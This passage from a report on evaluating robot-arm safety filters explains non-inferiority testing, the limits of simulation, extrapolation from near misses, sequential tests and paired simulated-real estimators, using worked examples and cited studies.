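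Treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026). To support a claim that a new filter is about as safe as an established one, a tester needs a non-inferiority test like the one for lost performance, with the margin set to the largest acceptable increase in the violation rate. The new filter passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in violation rates (new minus old) lies below the margin.

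The table shows two invented studies with a margin of 0.5 percentage points and independent trials.

| Trials per filter | Old filter's rate | New filter's rate | 95% interval for the difference (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | −0.71 to 1.11 | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | −0.09 to 0.49 | Not worse by more than the margin |

Neither study finds a significant difference in violation rates, but only the larger one rules out an unacceptable increase. In the smaller study, the new filter's true violation rate could be more than double the old one's.

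In *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, Axelsson (2025) notes that many researchers recommend 90% power for these trials. If both filters have a true violation rate of 1%, reaching 90% power with a 0.5-percentage-point margin takes about 8,300 independent trials per filter.

The choice of margin also needs evidence. According to Axelsson, a widespread guideline in medicine limits the margin to half the benefit that earlier trials have firmly established for the old treatment. If an established filter prevents at least 8 violations per 1,000 trials, the margin should be at most 4 per 1,000. But measuring that benefit requires trials without a filter, which are often too dangerous to run with people, so the margin may depend on a simulation.

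Careless testing tends to hide differences between filters. This makes it harder to show that a new filter is better, but easier for the new filter to pass a non-inferiority trial. If participants rarely go near the arm, for example, both filters will have almost no violations and the new one will pass easily. Testers should therefore decide before the study how much exposure a valid trial needs.

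Axelsson also warns about chains of comparisons, which could easily arise with software updates. If each version can be up to 0.5 percentage points worse than the one before, four updates could raise the violation rate from 1% to almost 3% without any update failing the comparison. Comparing every update with the original filter prevents this.

### What a million simulated runs can't fix

Since human trials are so expensive, it is tempting to make up the numbers in simulation. Simulated runs reduce random error, but they don't change the validity gap. If a simulation's true violation rate differs from the real one by a gap b, the typical error of an estimate from N independent runs is:

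typical error = √(b² + p(1 − p)/N)

Suppose the simulated violation rate, p, is 5% and the gap between it and the real rate is 2 percentage points. The typical error is then 3.0 points with 100 runs and 2.0 points with a million, and more runs cannot reduce it below the 2-point gap.

In the *Deception Game* tests, a million runs with each simulated pedestrian would estimate every failure rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but the rates would still differ as much between pedestrians as they do now. Likewise, a million simulated runs without a violation would put the upper limit on the violation rate at three in a million, but only for the simulated people. The limit for real people would still depend on trials with real people, or on evidence about how much they differ from the simulated ones.

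### From near misses to collisions

Near misses happen more often than collisions, so they provide more data. Traffic researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crash risk from the most severe near misses. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) measures severity by time to collision, which reaches zero in a crash. The method fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the cases below a threshold, then extends the curve to zero.

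For a robot arm, a near miss might be any moment when a hand comes within 10 cm of the arm while it is moving. The chance that a near miss turns into contact is then:

chance of contact = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the distance from the threshold to contact, in this case 10 cm. The scale σ describes how far past the threshold near misses typically go, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the more extreme ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). If there are two near misses an hour and σ is 2 cm, the result depends heavily on ξ:

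| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes contact | Average time between contacts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | No contact ever |
| 0 | 0.7% | 74 hours |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 16 hours |

With only 25 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2, so the data could hardly distinguish these three rows. Several hundred near misses would narrow the range considerably.

More data would not show whether the curve is right beyond the observed near misses. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied this kind of model to sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars. With no confirmed crashes to check it against, the researchers compared its predictions with the observed numbers of near misses. The model predicted too many severe near misses and too few milder ones, which casts doubt on its predictions about crashes.

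A safety filter makes it even harder to extrapolate from near misses to collisions. The filter normally brakes as a hand approaches, so most near misses end safely for the same reason. A collision may have a different cause, such as a camera losing sight of the hand, and a tester can learn little about how often that happens from a thousand near misses in which the filter braked in time. Before using near misses to predict collisions, a tester should check that they predict contacts in a setup where contact is harmless, for example with a padded arm, and confirm that the near misses and the contacts have the same causes.

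### Stopping early

In a conventional study, researchers fix the number of trials in advance and analyse the results once. Adding trials because the first result was disappointing gives the filter extra chances to pass. Under the requirement of 45 trials with no failures or 77 with one, a filter with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 10% chance of passing the 45-trial test. If a tester responds to a single failure by continuing to 77 trials, the overall chance of passing rises to about 14.5%, and further extensions would raise it again.

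A sequential test lets researchers check the data repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed one to compare the success rates of two robot programs. After each pair of trials, researchers either conclude that one program is better or run more trials, up to a maximum set beforehand. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, such as partial completion of a task, and reports needing up to 50% fewer trials on real robots and up to 70% fewer in simulation. *AnyRank* (2026) uses sequential tests to rank several programs at once.

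Snyder and colleagues tested robots that handle objects, and their method assumes independent trials. In a study with people, the tester should treat each participant's trials as a group, since one unusually bold person could otherwise trigger an early decision.

Sequential tests let testers stop a study early if a filter turns out to be dangerous, which spares later participants the risk. But they don't make a given number of trials without a violation stronger evidence of safety. To show with 95% confidence that a violation rate is below 1%, a tester needs at least 299 independent trials without a violation, because a filter that fails 1% of the time has more than a 5% chance of completing any smaller number without one.

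### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated runs can still reduce the number of real trials if the tester measures the simulation's error and corrects for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a paired estimator. They run n trials both on the real robot and in a matching simulation, and N more in simulation only. Then:

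estimate = mean simulated result over the N runs + mean of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

The second term removes the simulation's average error, provided that the pairs and the extra runs represent the same mix of situations. The variance is:

variance = σ_f²/N + σ_ε²/n

Here σ_f² is the variance of the simulated results and σ_ε² is the variance of the real-minus-simulated differences. When N is large, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the differences.

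Suppose a tester wants to know how often people have near misses with an arm and runs 100 independent paired trials:

| | Near miss in simulation | No near miss in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss with a real person | 14 | 6 |
| No near miss with a real person | 2 | 78 |

The real trials alone give a rate of 20%, with a standard error of 4.0 points. The simulation gives 16% for the same 100 situations, which is 4 points too low. In 10,000 further simulated runs, the rate is 12%, which suggests that those 100 situations were a little harder than average. Adding the missing 4 points to this 12% gives a combined estimate of 16%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Real trials alone would need about 200 people, with one trial each, to be as precise.

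This works because the simulation usually predicted which trials would have a near miss. If it had produced the same totals but matched the real results only by chance, the standard error would have been 5.4 points, worse than using no simulation at all. The remedy is to give the simulated results less weight when they predict poorly. With the best weight, the variance is:

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

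Here σ² is the variance of the real results and r is the correlation between real and simulated results. When N is large, the number of real trials needed falls by a fraction of about r², as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) explain in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the number of real trials by about half, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the weighted version on self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. Mahboob and colleagues instead used a set of simulators to "bet" on whether the next real result would be above or below the running average, and gave that result more weight when the bet was confident.

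| Study | Real robot's task | Correlation | Saving | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues | Moving objects with an arm | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials | None |
| Badithela and colleagues | Same, with another program | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials | None |
| Badithela and colleagues | Same program, easier starting positions | −0.05 | None | None |
| Luo and colleagues | Distance from other vehicles at intersections | 0.995 | 138 real samples did the work of 807 | None recruited |
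| Luo and colleagues | Walking at a commanded speed | 0.07 | Almost none | None |
| Mahboob and colleagues | Moving a bucket to a target | Not needed | Usually a smaller error from the same 30 trials | None |

The savings in the first two rows are smaller than the 52% and 35% expected from the r² rule. One likely reason is that Badithela and colleagues used wider intervals that come with a guarantee for small samples. They also didn't adjust the weight on the simulation. Adding simulated runs, up to 50,000, didn't help beyond a certain point because only 60 real trials were available to measure the simulation's error.

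The self-driving result is unusual because the simulator rebuilt each recorded road scene, so the simulated car faced almost the same situation as the real one. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small program to predict the real result from the simulated one. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, partly because the training used up some of the pairs.

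None of these studies tested people working with a robot, and pairing would be much harder if they did. Even without people, Badithela and colleagues found that a robot can succeed once and fail the next time from the same starting position. They reduced this problem by using the same random seed in both settings and averaging 20 simulated runs around each real starting point. A random seed can't control what a real worker does, however. A real worker and a simulated one may start in the same pose, but if the real worker hesitates for half a second, the robot responds and the two encounters soon have little in common.

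Replaying the worker's recorded movements in simulation would keep each pair closely matched, but the extra simulated runs would need recordings from many more people. Those people would have to be recorded working beside the same filter, since they may move differently beside another one. A tester could instead pair averages, for example by comparing each participant's near-miss rate with that of a simulated person of the same height and reaching speed. Averaging removes some of the randomness but leaves only one pair per participant. The betting method avoids pairing, but it still assumes independent trials, and Mahboob and colleagues have not yet proved how well their practical version approximates the ideal one.

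Rare violations are a problem for all of these methods. If 100 paired trials produce no violations in either setting, every difference is zero, so the correction and its estimated variance are zero too. The formula would then return the simulated rate with a tiny margin of error, as if the simulation were perfect. But by the rule of three, violations that the simulation misses could still occur in up to 3% of encounters with real people. Paired estimators are therefore better suited to quantities that every trial measures, such as closest approach or time taken, than to violations that may never appear in the real trials.
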